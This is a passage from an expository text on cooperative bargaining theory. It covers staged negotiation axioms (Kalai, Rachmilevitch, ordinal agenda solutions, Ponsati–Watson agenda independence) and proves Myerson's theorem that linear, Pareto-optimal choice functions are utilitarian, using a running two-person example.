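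A defender of the axiom can reply that the parties in $A$ can reach every point of $S$, so they are free to discuss only those points first, even if $S$ described a different problem elsewhere. That reply is good if anyone may propose any first stage, because a party can then exploit a rule that fails the axiom for even one split by proposing that split. It is weaker if law, custom or the subject matter limits the available splits. The individually rational utilitarian rule failed above because Xenia received 8 units in the first stage that she would have had to give back in the larger set. If such stages never arise, the case against that rule needs a different argument.

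## What happens when only some ways of splitting a negotiation are allowed

Kalai's axiom covers every first stage that fits inside the larger feasible set, including stages that no real negotiator would propose. Rachmilevitch uses a weaker condition, which asks only that some interim contract be harmless, however small, and the proportional rules are again the only ones that satisfy it. But a milder version of Kalai's equation also allows a form of the utilitarian rule. If the parties follow a single agenda known in advance, they can use a rule that needs no comparison of utilities. If early agreements lapse when later talks fail, the Nash rule passes a different staging test.

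### A contract to cover the wait

The interim improvement axiom concerns parties who know that $S$ is feasible and are waiting to hear whether they can have the larger set $T$. Rachmilevitch requires that $S$ contain a point $d'$, better than the baseline $d$ for everyone, such that

$$f(S, d') = f(S, d) \quad \text{and} \quad f(T, d') = f(T, d).$$

The parties can then sign $d'$ as their fallback for the wait without affecting the final agreement.

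Interim improvement looks much less demanding than Kalai's axiom because it requires only that some harmless contract exist. Kalai's axiom requires a particular contract, the rule's own choice from $S$, to be harmless.

Suppose Xenia and Yuri know that they can have $S$ ($x + 4y \le 8$) and are waiting to hear whether they can have $A$ ($2x + y \le 18$). Under the egalitarian rule, they can sign (1, 1) now and still finish at (1.6, 1.6) in $S$ or (6, 6) in $A$. Under the Nash rule, no contract leaves both outcomes unchanged. A contract must give Xenia four units for each of Yuri's to keep the outcome in $S$ at (4, 1), but it must give Yuri two units for each of Xenia's to keep the outcome in $A$ at (4.5, 9). If they sign (2, 0.5), for example, the outcome in $S$ remains (4, 1), but the outcome in $A$ moves to about (5.38, 7.25).

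Rachmilevitch's proof that only proportional rules satisfy this axiom, given his others, shows how small contracts add up to Kalai's full axiom. Once the parties have signed $d'$, they face the same kind of problem from a higher baseline, so there must be a second harmless contract above the first, then a third, and so on. If the contracts stopped short of the edge of $S$, the axiom would supply another, so some sequence of them rises to the edge. No contract can give anyone more than $f(S, d)$ does, because each leaves the outcome in $S$ unchanged and no one ends below the baseline. If the edge slopes, the only edge point that gives no one more than $f(S, d)$ does is $f(S, d)$ itself, so the contracts approach it. The outcome in $T$ stays the same at every step and, by continuity, in the limit. This gives $f(T, f(S, d)) = f(T, d)$, which is Kalai's equation.

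Continuity matters here because interim improvement alone does not imply Kalai's axiom, as Rachmilevitch shows with the lexicographic extension of the egalitarian rule. That rule failed Kalai's axiom when the parties settled the box with top corner (2, 10) before the larger set $x + y \le 14$. It passes interim improvement on the same pair because the contract (1, 1) changes neither outcome. Harmless contracts can rise only as far as (2, 2), where Xenia reaches her limit, so they never get near (2, 10), the fallback that Kalai's axiom would test. The reverse implication also fails, because the rule "stay at the disagreement point" satisfies Kalai's axiom but its outcome changes whenever a contract raises the baseline.

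The axiom is strong because it requires a single contract to suit two different feasible sets. Rachmilevitch finds that all the major rules satisfy a version for parties who already know their feasible set. Another of his variants lets a contract raise some people's fallbacks and leave others' unchanged. This variant again allows proportional rules with some weights equal to zero, including dictatorship.

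He also argues that interim improvement is incompatible with scale invariance, for any rule that ignores options below the baseline. Triangles show why. Under scale invariance, a rule gives Xenia some fixed fraction of her best hope in every triangle with its corner at the baseline, and Yuri some fixed fraction of his. A contract is then harmless only if it lies on the line from the baseline to the rule's choice. That line points in different directions in $S$ and $A$, so no contract that benefits both people is harmless in both sets. (Rachmilevitch argues from two boxes instead, but there the argument has a gap, because the Nash rule picks the top corner of a box whatever contract the parties sign.)

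An obvious objection is that the parties could leave the baseline unchanged and write a contingent contract, with one clause for $S$ and another for $T$. Rachmilevitch replies that his axiom allows this, but that agreeing on a default is often simpler and cheaper than agreeing on a clause for every case. He adds that a contingent contract takes effect only after the uncertainty resolves, so it gives no protection against a breakdown before then. This last point is his best, but it is not decisive, because Xenia and Yuri could sign a contingent contract for (4, 1) or (4.5, 9) and add a clause about what happens if the venture collapses early. Since the contract already fixes the final outcome, the extra clause cannot distort it, even under the Nash rule. The axiom therefore matters most where the parties cannot write such contracts, perhaps because they cannot yet describe the options that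 may become available.

### Sparing the utilitarian rule

The individually rational utilitarian rule maximises the sum of utilities over points at or above the baseline. It fails Kalai's axiom for some splits but not others. Settling $S$ before $A$ changed the outcome for Xenia and Yuri, but settling the mirror image $S'$ first did not.

In his 2021 paper on utilitarianism, Rachmilevitch weakens Kalai's axiom to a condition he calls monotone step-by-step negotiations, which the individually rational utilitarian rule satisfies. The name suggests that the condition applies only to splits in which nobody does worse in the larger set than in the smaller one. The example fits that reading, since Xenia loses 8 units in the move from $S$ to $A$, but nobody loses anything in the move from $S'$ to $A$.

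The utilitarian rule would pass a test restricted in this way. If the point with the largest sum in $T$ already gives everyone at least what they got from $S$, making the agreement on $S$ the new baseline removes only other points from consideration, so that point still has the largest sum. The Nash rule would still fail. Both people gain when the outcome moves from (4, 1) in $S$ to (4.5, 9) in $A$, but settling $S$ first changes the final result to (6.25, 5.5).

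Rachmilevitch combines the monotone axiom with several classical ones, including symmetry and a mild efficiency condition called conflict freeness. Conflict freeness requires strong Pareto optimality only in problems where everyone can have their best outcome at once, such as a box. Only the individually rational utilitarian rule satisfies all these axioms. If weak Pareto optimality replaces conflict freeness, the egalitarian rule also qualifies, but no other rule does. Myerson had derived the same two families from uncertainty instead of stages.

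The two efficiency conditions differ in the box where Xenia can get up to 2 and Yuri up to 10. Conflict freeness requires (2, 10), which the utilitarian rule picks, while weak Pareto optimality also allows the egalitarian choice of (2, 2). For someone who accepts the other axioms, the case for the egalitarian rule therefore depends on whether a rule may withhold 8 units from Yuri when giving them would take nothing from Xenia. Few egalitarians would choose this case to defend their view. Their best defence comes from Kalai's setting, where units given to Yuri now become part of Yuri's baseline later.

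The same paper shows that Kalai's theorem about proportional rules still holds with the monotone axiom in place of the original, if we also assume continuity. The utilitarian rule is not a counterexample, because Kalai requires everyone to gain something from every agreement, and the utilitarian rule leaves Yuri with nothing in $S$. So the case for proportional rules still needs the requirement that everyone gain, even though it doesn't need all the splits that Kalai's axiom covers. A utilitarian has an obvious reason to reject that requirement, because in $S$ each unit given to Yuri takes four from Xenia.

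### One agenda, known in advance

In many negotiations, the parties cannot choose the order in which they settle issues. For example, a union and an employer sign a new contract every year, and business partners divide their profits every quarter. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) models such cases with a feasible set that grows continuously as new issues come to the table. A function $f$ gives the time at which each pair of utilities $(x, y)$ becomes available, so the feasible set at time $t$ contains every point with $f(x, y) \le t$. A rule then selects a path of interim agreements, one for each moment.

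Their staging condition requires that parties who restart from any agreement on the path follow the rest of the same path. They call it time consistency, although it doesn't involve uncertainty. They point out that it is much weaker than Kalai's axiom, because it applies to one given agenda, whereas Kalai requires the same outcome for every choice of first stage.

To find the path, suppose that the parties have just reached an efficient agreement at time $t$, and that a short time $\Delta t$ passes. Let $f_i$ be the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to person $i$'s utility. It works like a price, in units of time, for giving person $i$ a little more. To a close approximation, the parties can afford any small gains $\Delta u_1, \dots, \Delta u_n$ that satisfy

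$$f_1\,\Delta u_1 + \dots + f_n\,\Delta u_n \le \Delta t.$$

If they use the Nash rule, they maximise the product of these gains within the budget. The product is largest when they spend the same amount on each person, so $f_i\,\Delta u_i = \Delta t / n$. Dividing by $\Delta t$ and letting the step shrink to zero gives

$$u_i'(t) = \frac{1}{n f_i}.$$

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule leads to the same equation. If person $i$ received the entire step, their gain would be $\Delta t / f_i$. The rule gives everyone the same fraction of this maximum, which is $1/n$ under the budget, so person $i$ again gains $\Delta t / (n f_i)$. The two rules agree on triangles, and a thin slice of a smooth set is almost a triangle. The difference between the rules over a short step shrinks faster than the step itself, so the total difference approaches zero as the number of steps grows. O'Neill and colleagues show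 that any rule that agrees with these two on triangles and permits this kind of straight-line approximation produces the same path.

Take the agenda $f(x, y) = x + e^y - 1$, starting from (0, 0). The prices are $f_x = 1$ for Xenia and $f_y = e^y$ for Yuri, so

$$x' = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad y' = \frac{1}{2e^y}.$$

The solution is $x = t/2$ and $e^y = 1 + t/2$. At time 6, Xenia has 3 and Yuri has $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If they instead wait until time 6 and apply the Nash rule once, they maximise $xy$ along the edge $x + e^y = 7$ and get about (3.78, 1.17). As they divide the bargaining into more stages of equal length, the outcome moves from (3.78, 1.17) towards (3, 1.39).

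| Number of stages up to time 6 | Nash rule at each stage | Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.78, 1.17) | (3.69, 1.20) |
| 2 | (3.44, 1.27) | (3.41, 1.28) |
| 6 | (3.16, 1.34) | (3.16, 1.35) |
| Limit | (3, 1.39) | (3, 1.39) |

The limiting path doesn't depend on how either person measures utility. Suppose Yuri switches from $y$ to $v = e^y - 1$, which ranks every outcome in the same order. The agenda becomes $x + v$, so one unit of either person's utility uses one unit of the budget, and at time 6 $x = v = 3$. Converting $v = 3$ back gives $y = \ln 4$, the same outcome as before. In general, if a new scale stretches Yuri's utility by some factor near the current agreement, the budget needed for each unit falls by that factor and the number of units he gains rises by it, so his half of the budget gives him the same real improvement.

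This property covers any smooth increasing transformation, while scale invariance covers only changes of unit and zero point. That is why O'Neill and colleagues call their solution the ordinal solution. The one-shot Nash rule lacks this property. It picks (3, 3) when applied to $x$ and $v$ at time 6, which leaves Yuri with 1.39 on his original scale instead of 1.17.

O'Neill and colleagues do not assume this stronger invariance. Their axioms are efficiency at every moment, symmetry, ordinary scale invariance, time consistency and a form of continuity. Only the ordinal rule satisfies all five. Applying the one-shot Nash rule at every moment from the original baseline violates only time consistency.

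In Nash's original model, no efficient, symmetric rule for two people can be ordinal, a result whose proof O'Neill and colleagues credit to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Suppose Xenia and Yuri divide one unit, so that $x + y \le 1$, and replace $x$ with $x^2$ and $y$ with $1 - (1 - y)^2$. Both changes are increasing, and together they map the feasible set onto itself and leave the baseline at (0, 0). The problem is the same as before, so the rule must give the same numbers. But an ordinal rule must also convert its old answer to the new scales, which turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.25, 0.75). Only the two endpoints of the efficient edge stay where they are, and symmetry excludes both. An agenda adds the information needed to choose a point, because the feasible sets that the parties pass through on the way show how to compare small gains.

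The ordinal rule also helps explain Kalai's result. O'Neill and colleagues describe it as egalitarian at each instant, with the slope of the current edge as the exchange rate between people's utilities. Unlike the fixed rate in Kalai's rules, this rate comes from the problem itself and changes as the agenda advances.

The drawback is that the outcome depends on the agenda. If the feasible set grows through scaled copies of $A$, Yuri always gains two units for each one Xenia gains, and they finish at (4.5, 9). Suppose instead that the set first grows through scaled copies of $S$, and its edge then gradually tilts until it matches the edge of $A$. Xenia and Yuri reach (4, 1) by the end of the first phase. After that, Yuri never gains more than two units for each one Xenia gains, so Xenia finishes with at least 6.25. Time consistency determines what should happen under a given agenda, but a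 party who can choose the agenda has as much to gain as under Nash's rule, which Kalai's critics favour.

The number of rounds in a negotiation can change which rule it leads to. In *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints*, Hu and Rocheteau (2020) study a buyer with limited funds who bargains with a seller over a divisible good. They split the sale into $N$ rounds, and in each round the two sides alternate offers for one portion of the good. If talks fail in one round, earlier deals still stand. When the risk of talks ending between offers becomes negligible, a single round leads to a weighted version of the Nash rule, and infinitely many tiny rounds lead to a proportional rule. This proportional rule coincides with the ordinal rule while the buyer still has money, because a payment then transfers utility one for one and the exchange rate along the edge stays constant.

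In this model the buyer prefers one round and the seller prefers infinitely many. If both have equal bargaining power, a gradual sale splits the surplus equally. In a single sale where the buyer runs out of money, the buyer's share is $u'/(u' + c')$, where $u'$ is the buyer's value for one more unit and $c'$ is the seller's cost of making it. If the money runs out when another unit would be worth three times its cost, the buyer takes three quarters of the surplus. Selling in small portions delays the point at which the shortage of money affects the terms. Both sides understand this, so they would disagree about the number of rounds before they discussed any price.

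The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had earlier proposed a rule that works in stages within a single feasible set. The discrete version gives each of two people half of the most they could gain if the other stayed at the baseline. The result becomes the new baseline, and the process repeats until no gains remain. On Xenia and Yuri's set at time 6, this leads from (0, 0) to about (3, 0.97), then (3.68, 1.18), and finally about (3.71, 1.19).

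Several economists have tried to unify such procedures. Anbarci and Sun (2013), in *Robustness of intermediate agreements and bargaining solutions*, derive the Nash, proportional and discrete Raiffa rules from different conditions on how intermediate agreements affect the outcome. Trockel (2014), in *Robustness of intermediate agreements for the discrete Raiffa solution*, found a counterexample to their Raiffa result and supplied a modified version. In the model in *Integrating Raiffa and Nash approaches to bargaining using interim agreements*, self-interested bargainers follow a stepwise path like Raiffa's, which converges to the Nash outcome as the frictions in bargaining disappear. Splitting a negotiation into stages therefore favours no single rule, because the rule that results depends on which stages the parties may use and what they may change later.

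### Agreements that later talks can reopen

Under Kalai's axiom, an agreement on $S$ sets a floor for the second stage but does not commit the parties to the actions they agreed on. They may choose any point of $T$ that leaves nobody below the floor, even if this undoes the whole first-stage agreement. Many real agreements cannot be undone in this way. For example, once a city has built a road, it cannot reverse that decision in next year's budget talks.

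Suppose $A$ and $B$ are now two separate projects, and Xenia and Yuri will carry out both. Their combined feasible set, $A + B$, contains every sum of a point from $A$ and a point from $B$. Yuri benefits more easily from $A$ and Xenia from $B$, and each could get 18 from that project. If he takes all of $A$ and she takes all of $B$, they reach (18, 18), the best equal outcome.

Under the egalitarian rule, they settle $A$ first at (6, 6). If they can reopen that agreement when $B$ arrives, they each gain another 12 and finish at (18, 18), as Kalai's axiom requires. If they have already carried out their agreement on $A$, they can divide only $B$, which adds (6, 6) and brings them to (12, 12). Each gets a third less than if they could reopen the agreement, because dividing each project equally prevents them from trading across projects.

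This does not violate Kalai's axiom, since the second-stage feasible set is no longer $A + B$, but it limits what the axiom guarantees. A rule that is unaffected by staging when the parties can renegotiate may still cause losses when they cannot, and other rules cause smaller losses.

| Rule | $A + B$ at once | $A$, then $B$, with $A$ locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (18, 18) | (12, 12) |
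| Nash | (18, 18) | (13.5, 13.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (18, 18) | (13.5, 13.5) |
| Utilitarian, equal weights | (18, 18) | (18, 18) |

Negotiators nevertheless often settle issues one by one. In *All in good time*, Heifetz and Ponsati attribute this to the parties' uncertainty about each other. If it is unclear whether one issue offers any gains, keeping issues separate avoids bundling a good deal with a bad one. It also keeps a hard issue from delaying an easy one. *The game of negotiations* describes a similar dispute over when to implement agreements. Waiting for a complete deal can let a few unresolved issues block a large package, but it also leaves the parties free to make new concessions on earlier issues, which can help them settle the last contentious one.

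Delaying implementation also changes which rules pass a staging test. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* (Ponsati and Watson, 1997) compares four procedures for two people bargaining over several issues. In one, the parties settle all the issues together. In another, they settle the issues in sequence but implement nothing until they have resolved every one. A rule satisfies "agenda independence" if it gives the same outcome under both of these procedures. Ponsati and Watson prove that the Nash rule is the only rule that satisfies this property along with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a weak monotonicity condition for separate issues.

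This doesn't contradict Kalai's theorem, even though the Nash rule fails his staging test, because the two results assume different fallbacks. When nothing takes effect until the end, an early agreement lapses if later talks fail, so it doesn't raise anyone's baseline.

Suppose Xenia and Yuri first agree to give all of project $A$ to Yuri, at (0, 18), and then turn to project $B$. If the first agreement is already in force, Yuri keeps his 18 units even if talks over $B$ break down. The Nash rule then divides $B$ at (9, 4.5), and they finish at (9, 22.5). If the first agreement is only provisional, Yuri would lose his 18 units in a breakdown, so the baseline is still (0, 0). The Nash rule then maximises the product of their total gains, which gives all of $B$ to Xenia. They finish at (18, 18), the same as in joint bargaining.

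This example also illustrates the connection Ponsati and Watson draw with independence of irrelevant alternatives. The provisional deal removes many points from $A + B$, but (18, 18) is still available and the baseline has not moved, so a rule that satisfies independence must still choose it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which violates independence, would move to (13.5, 20.25). The parties must look ahead in the first stage, because if they applied the Nash rule to $A$ alone, they would provisionally agree on (4.5, 9) and finish at about (20.25, 10.13).

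*Step-by-step negotiations and the Nash bargaining solution* (Nakamura, 2024) also connects the Nash rule with negotiation in stages, and gives characterisations that use no efficiency axiom.

A stricter requirement is that all four of Ponsati and Watson's procedures lead to the same outcome, and they prove that the utilitarian rule with equal weights is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets it. The table shows this rule's advantage when agreements are final. The largest total from two projects together is the largest total from $A$ plus the largest total from $B$, so settling them separately loses nothing. The other three rules aim for balance within each project, which lowers the total when the projects favour different people.

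Utilitarian bargaining does not generally produce an even split, however, and (18, 18) arises here because the projects are mirror images. If the second project is another copy of $A$, the utilitarian rule gives Yuri all of both and the outcome is (0, 36). The egalitarian rule gives (12, 12) whether the parties settle the two projects together or one at a time, so lock-in leaves them no worse off. Even when $B$ is due to come next, the utilitarian rule requires Xenia to accept (0, 18) in the first project and rely on the second to compensate her. If $B$ falls through after they have carried out $A$, she gets nothing.

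## Myerson's linearity theorem: agreeing before or after uncertainty resolves

In the last example, Xenia and Yuri carried out both projects. Suppose now that a fair coin decides whether they get $A$ ($2x + y \le 18$), where Yuri has more to gain, or $B$ ($x + 2y \le 18$), where Xenia does. Much of the arithmetic carries over, because an even chance of each project is worth half as much as having both. But only one project will happen, so a person who accepts less in it gets nothing in return from the other. Myerson's first theorem identifies the rules under which it makes no difference whether the parties agree on a plan before the toss or after it.

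### A choice function without a baseline

Myerson works with social choice functions. Like a bargaining rule, a social choice function $F$ picks one point from each feasible set, but without a disagreement point. His feasible sets are convex and comprehensive. Since no baseline sets a lower limit, comprehensive now means that if the parties can reach a point, they can also reach every point below it. The triangles therefore extend downwards, and $A$ now includes points such as (5, −3). These extra points don't affect any choice in the examples. The egalitarian and Nash rules fit the model if we fix the zero of each person's utility once and use (0, 0) as the baseline in every problem. The proof below also assumes that the sets are closed and that there is a limit to what each person can get.

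Suppose a lottery gives the parties the set $S$ with probability $\lambda$ and the set $T$ otherwise. A plan made in advance specifies a point $s$ for the first case and a point $t$ for the second, and its expected utilities are $\lambda s + (1-\lambda)t$. The averaged set $\lambda S + (1-\lambda)T$ contains the expected utilities of all such plans, so agreeing in advance means choosing from this set. A rule is linear if

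$$F(\lambda S + (1-\lambda)T) = \lambda F(S) + (1-\lambda)F(T)$$

for all feasible sets and all probabilities. The left side is the outcome of agreeing before the lottery, and the right side is the expected outcome of waiting. Baris (2012), in *Essays on Uncertainty in Public Economics and Cooperative Bargaining*, calls this the "no timing effect" condition and explains that under it bargainers cannot gain by strategically delaying or hurrying their talks.

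### The coin toss

For a fair coin, the averaged set $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B$ contains the non-negative points with

$$2x + y \le 27 \quad \text{and} \quad x + 2y \le 27.$$

This set is symmetric, and its two sloping edges meet at (9, 9). All the rules pick that corner if Xenia and Yuri agree before the toss, but the rules differ if Xenia and Yuri wait until after it.

| Rule | If $A$ comes up | If $B$ comes up | Average from waiting | Agreeing early |
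|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (9, 9) |
| Nash | (4.5, 9) | (9, 4.5) | (6.75, 6.75) | (9, 9) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (4.5, 9) | (9, 4.5) | (6.75, 6.75) | (9, 9) |
| Utilitarian, equal weights | (0, 18) | (18, 0) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) |

Under the egalitarian rule, each person expects 3 units less if they wait until after the toss to agree, because they miss a trade. The trade starts from (6, 6) in both sets. In $A$, Xenia can give up one unit so that Yuri gains two, and in $B$ the roles are reversed. If they promise each other both concessions before the toss, each has an even chance of losing one unit or gaining two, an average gain of half a unit. They can repeat this bargain six times, until Xenia has nothing left to concede in $A$ and Yuri has nothing left to concede in $B$, which gives each an expected gain of 3 units.

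The trade is possible because the exchange rate between their utilities at (6, 6) differs between the two sets. If the coin toss were between $A$ and a half-sized copy of $A$, the two edges would have the same slope and there would be nothing to trade. The egalitarian and Nash rules would then give the same result whether agreement came before or after the coin toss.

### After the coin has landed

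Only one plan reaches (9, 9). The utilities at any point in $A$ or $B$ add up to at most 18, so an average total of 18 requires a total of 18 in both cases. Yuri must therefore take everything if $A$ comes up, and Xenia must take everything if $B$ does.

Suppose $A$ comes up, so that the early plan gives Xenia 0 and Yuri 18. An arbitrator who applied the egalitarian rule to $A$ afresh would award (6, 6). Yuri would lose 12 units and never agree to this, so the change would require an arbitrator with the power to revise the plan, or a court that refused to enforce such a lopsided contract. But if both people foresee the revision, they can't rely on the early plan, and each expects only 6, a third less than if the arbitrator could resist revising it. A utilitarian arbitrator would have no reason to revise the plan, since (0, 18) is also the utilitarian choice from $A$ alone.

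They could compromise by guaranteeing $c$ units to whoever loses the toss. The winner then gets $18 - 2c$, and before the toss each person expects

$$\tfrac12 c + \tfrac12(18 - 2c) = 9 - \tfrac{c}{2}.$$

Each unit of protection for the loser therefore lowers each person's expected payoff by half a unit, so linearity and efficiency together rule out any guarantee here. Many people would still accept some reduction for that protection, and economists have long disputed whether to judge fairness before or after the toss.

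Requiring a utilitarian rule to be individually rational makes its outcome depend on timing again. Suppose each person could secure 3 units alone, whichever project comes up. After the toss, the rule maximises the sum over points that give both at least 3, so it picks (3, 12) from $A$ and (12, 3) from $B$, for an average of (7.5, 7.5). Before the toss, only *expected* utilities have to reach 3, so the rule picks (9, 9). Kalai's theorem depends on everyone gaining from each agreement, which Myerson's rule does not guarantee.

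The right to walk away can also make agreement impossible once people know too much. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, studies a committee of two factions deciding on a project. Nobody knows at first which faction will benefit, but the members gradually learn this if they delay. Since both factions have to support the project, they can approve it only while enough of this uncertainty remains.

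### The theorem and a proof

Myerson proved that every linear and Pareto optimal social choice function is utilitarian. In other words, there is a list of weights $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$, none of them negative and at least one positive, such that for every feasible set $S$ the choice $F(S)$ maximises

$$w \cdot u = w_1u_1 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

over $S$. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022), in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions*, state the theorem with weak Pareto optimality, and the following proof needs no more than that.

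Take any finite number of feasible sets $S_1, \dots, S_k$, and suppose that a lottery gives each of them the same chance. Let $T$ be their average. A lottery over $k$ sets is equivalent to a series of lotteries over two, so repeated use of linearity gives

$$F(T) = \frac{F(S_1) + \dots + F(S_k)}{k}.$$

The next step is to find weights for $T$. By weak Pareto optimality, no point of $T$ is better for everyone than $F(T)$. The points that *would* be better for everyone form a convex region just above $F(T)$. $T$ is convex too, and the two regions do not overlap. The separating hyperplane theorem therefore supplies a straight line between them (or a plane, with more than two people). The slope of this line gives weights $w$ such that

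$$w \cdot t \le w \cdot F(T) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ in } T.$$

No weight can be negative, because $T$ contains points at which any given person's utility is as low as we like, and a negative weight on that person would make the weighted sum at those points arbitrarily large.

The choice from each separate set must maximise the same weighted sum. Suppose $S_1$ contained a point $s$ with a larger weighted sum than $F(S_1)$. The parties could choose $s$ from $S_1$ and keep their choices from all the other sets. The average of this new plan belongs to $T$, and its weighted sum is larger than that of $F(T)$, which is impossible. So $F(S_1)$ maximises $w \cdot u$ over $S_1$, and the same argument applies to $S_2$ and the rest.

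So far we have weights that work for any finite number of feasible sets, but adding more sets might require different weights. We scale the weights so that they add up to 1, and let $W(S)$ contain every list of weights for which $F(S)$ has the largest weighted sum in $S$. Any finite number of these collections have a member in common. Each collection is a closed subset of the set of all possible weights, which is itself closed and bounded. By compactness, all the collections therefore have a member in common. That list of weights works for every feasible set, which completes the proof.

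This argument needs only fair coins. Two tosses give equal chances to four sets, three tosses to eight, and so on. If there are only three sets, the parties can list one of them twice. A rule that is unaffected by the timing of fair coin tosses is therefore utilitarian, and lotteries with other odds don't restrict the weights any further.

### How much one choice reveals

With two people, only the ratio of the weights matters. Let $r = w_1/w_2$, so one unit of Xenia's utility counts as much as $r$ units of Yuri's. Each choice limits the values $r$ can have.

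| Feasible set | Utilitarian choice | Ratios that support it | Egalitarian choice | Ratio that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | (8, 0) | at least 1/4 | (1.6, 1.6) | exactly 1/4 |
| $A$ | (0, 18) | at most 2 | (6, 6) | exactly 2 |
| $B$ | (18, 0) | at least 1/2 | (6, 6) | exactly 1/2 |

All the utilitarian choices are compatible with any ratio from 1/2 to 2. The egalitarian choices require a different ratio in each set, so the egalitarian rule cannot be linear. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules have the same problem because they also pick points in the middle of each sloping edge.

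On a triangle, a linear rule therefore gives one person everything unless the slope of the edge matches $r$ exactly. Curved sets allow compromises, but a compromise in one set commits the parties to extreme choices elsewhere. Suppose Xenia and Yuri can reach any non-negative point with $x^2 + y^2 \le 100$, and they settle on (6, 8). At that point, giving Xenia one more unit takes about three quarters of a unit from Yuri, so $r$ must be 3/4. If their rule is linear, this decision determines every choice in the table. They have to accept (0, 18) in $A$, even though they may have chosen (6, 8) because it looked balanced.

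The utilitarian rule also treats Xenia and Yuri less evenly when the coin is not fair. Suppose $A$ has a 90 per cent chance. The equal-weight utilitarian plan still gives everything to Yuri in $A$ and everything to Xenia in $B$, but now Xenia expects only 1.8 and Yuri expects 16.2. Xenia would much rather wait and apply the egalitarian rule after the toss, which would give her 6. If they apply the egalitarian rule before the toss instead, they each expect 6.6. That plan gives Xenia 18 and Yuri 0 in $B$, and gives Xenia about 5.33 and Yuri about 7.33 in $A$.

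An egalitarian can therefore accept that waiting is wasteful and conclude only that people should agree early. The fair coin results support this conclusion as well as they support utilitarianism, since every rule in the table reaches (9, 9) when people agree early. Getting from there to Myerson's theorem requires a further reason why late choices should match early ones. One possible reason is that people often have no chance to agree early, and a rule that wastes expected utility whenever that happens is a poor general policy.

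Another reason is that when the egalitarian settles early, what Xenia gets in $A$ depends on how likely $B$ was, even though $B$ did not happen. Her share of $A$ is 0 if the coin is fair and about 5.33 if $A$ has a 90 per cent chance. Under a linear rule, the plan for each case can be the choice from that case alone, whatever the odds. This makes the rule much easier to apply, because an arbitrator needn't reconstruct what might have happened. But an egalitarian can reply that the odds determine how much compensation Xenia could have expected from $B$, which seems relevant to how much she should give up in $A$.

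### Where the weights come from

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Symmetry determines them once the units of utility are chosen. A rule that treats both people alike must pick the point with $x = y$ from the curved set above. The edge has slope $-1$ at that point, so $r = 1$.

But the units are still arbitrary. If we measure Yuri's utility in units a third as large, the equal-weight rule gives him everything in both projects and is still linear. Baris points out that linearity is incompatible with scale invariance, and both properties appear in the title of an earlier discussion paper by Myerson (1978), *Linearity, Concavity, and Scale Invariance in Social Choice Functions*. As with Kalai's proportional rules, someone has to decide how to compare people's utilities, because the theorem doesn't determine that.

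Some of the weights may also be zero. For example, one rule gives Xenia the most she can get and uses Yuri's utility only to break ties. It picks (9, 0) from $A$, (18, 0) from $B$ and (13.5, 0) from their average, so the timing of the agreement makes no difference. It picks (4, 4) from the square $R$, and it is strongly Pareto optimal everywhere. This rule is a dictatorship, yet it satisfies both of Myerson's conditions (and scale invariance, which makes it an exception to the conflict just described). Kalai excludes dictatorships by requiring that everyone end above the baseline. That requirement makes no sense without a baseline, so Myerson's theorem needs some other condition to exclude them, for example that a large enough gain to Yuri can always justify a small enough loss to Xenia.

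### Ties

Not every utilitarian rule is linear, because two or more points may have the same weighted sum and the rule may choose among them inconsistently. Let $C$ be the triangle $x + y \le 10$. With equal weights, every point on its sloping edge is tied at 10, and it seems natural to pick the equal division, (5, 5). Suppose a fair coin decides between $C$ and $B$. If Xenia and Yuri wait, they get (5, 5) or (18, 0), an average of (11.5, 2.5). If they agree early, the largest expected sum is 14, and every point on the line from (9, 5) to (14, 0) reaches it. A utilitarian who always breaks ties in favour of the most equal outcome would choose (9, 5) rather than (11.5, 2.5), which violates linearity.

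To satisfy linearity, the rule has to pick (11.5, 2.5), the midpoint of the tied edge, just as (5, 5) is the midpoint of the tied edge in $C$. More generally, with two people and positive weights, a linear rule must go the same fraction of the way along every tied edge. This is because any feasible set with such an edge is the sum of a set without a tie, which has only one candidate, and a triangle whose whole edge is tied. These triangles differ only in size, and a linear rule chooses the corresponding point from each. The choice from the sum is then the sum of the two choices.

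Bachi and Rachmilevitch found that, for two people in Myerson's model, the linear and weakly Paretian functions are exactly the utilitarian functions with what they call "egalitarian tie-breaking". The example suggests why the name fits, even though the most equal point can be the wrong choice. On the tied edge from (9, 5) to (14, 0), Xenia gets at least 9 and Yuri at least 0, and the midpoint gives each of them 2.5 more than that. The midpoint is therefore the egalitarian choice if the baseline is each person's worst tied result. Choosing a different fixed fraction of the way along the edge corresponds to a proportional rule with unequal ratios. Kalai's rules therefore still apply within Myerson's theorem, but only to choices between options with the same weighted sum.

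With three or more people, the tied points can form a polygon, and choosing its centre of gravity is not linear in general. Breaking ties with a second list of weights, and any remaining ties with a third, is always linear. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, which presents Myerson's result as a property of "time independence", excludes ties from the start by considering only strictly convex sets. These have no straight edges, so the sum has a single maximum.

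### Bargaining before the game is known

*A fungibility theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates a closely related result that it credits to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. The theorem concerns policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every possible situation, and values, which each assign a number to every policy. It assumes that people can also choose between policies at random. If a policy is Pareto optimal with respect to the values, it maximises some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights.

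We can take the values to be Xenia's and Yuri's expected utilities. A policy then specifies a point in $A$ and a point in $B$. If the policy is Pareto optimal before the toss, the same weights must support both points. This is the middle part of the proof of Myerson's theorem, where a separating line for the averaged set also supports each separate choice. According to the post, the proof is essentially that of the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, and the economist John Harsanyi had reached a similar conclusion from stronger assumptions about rational preference.

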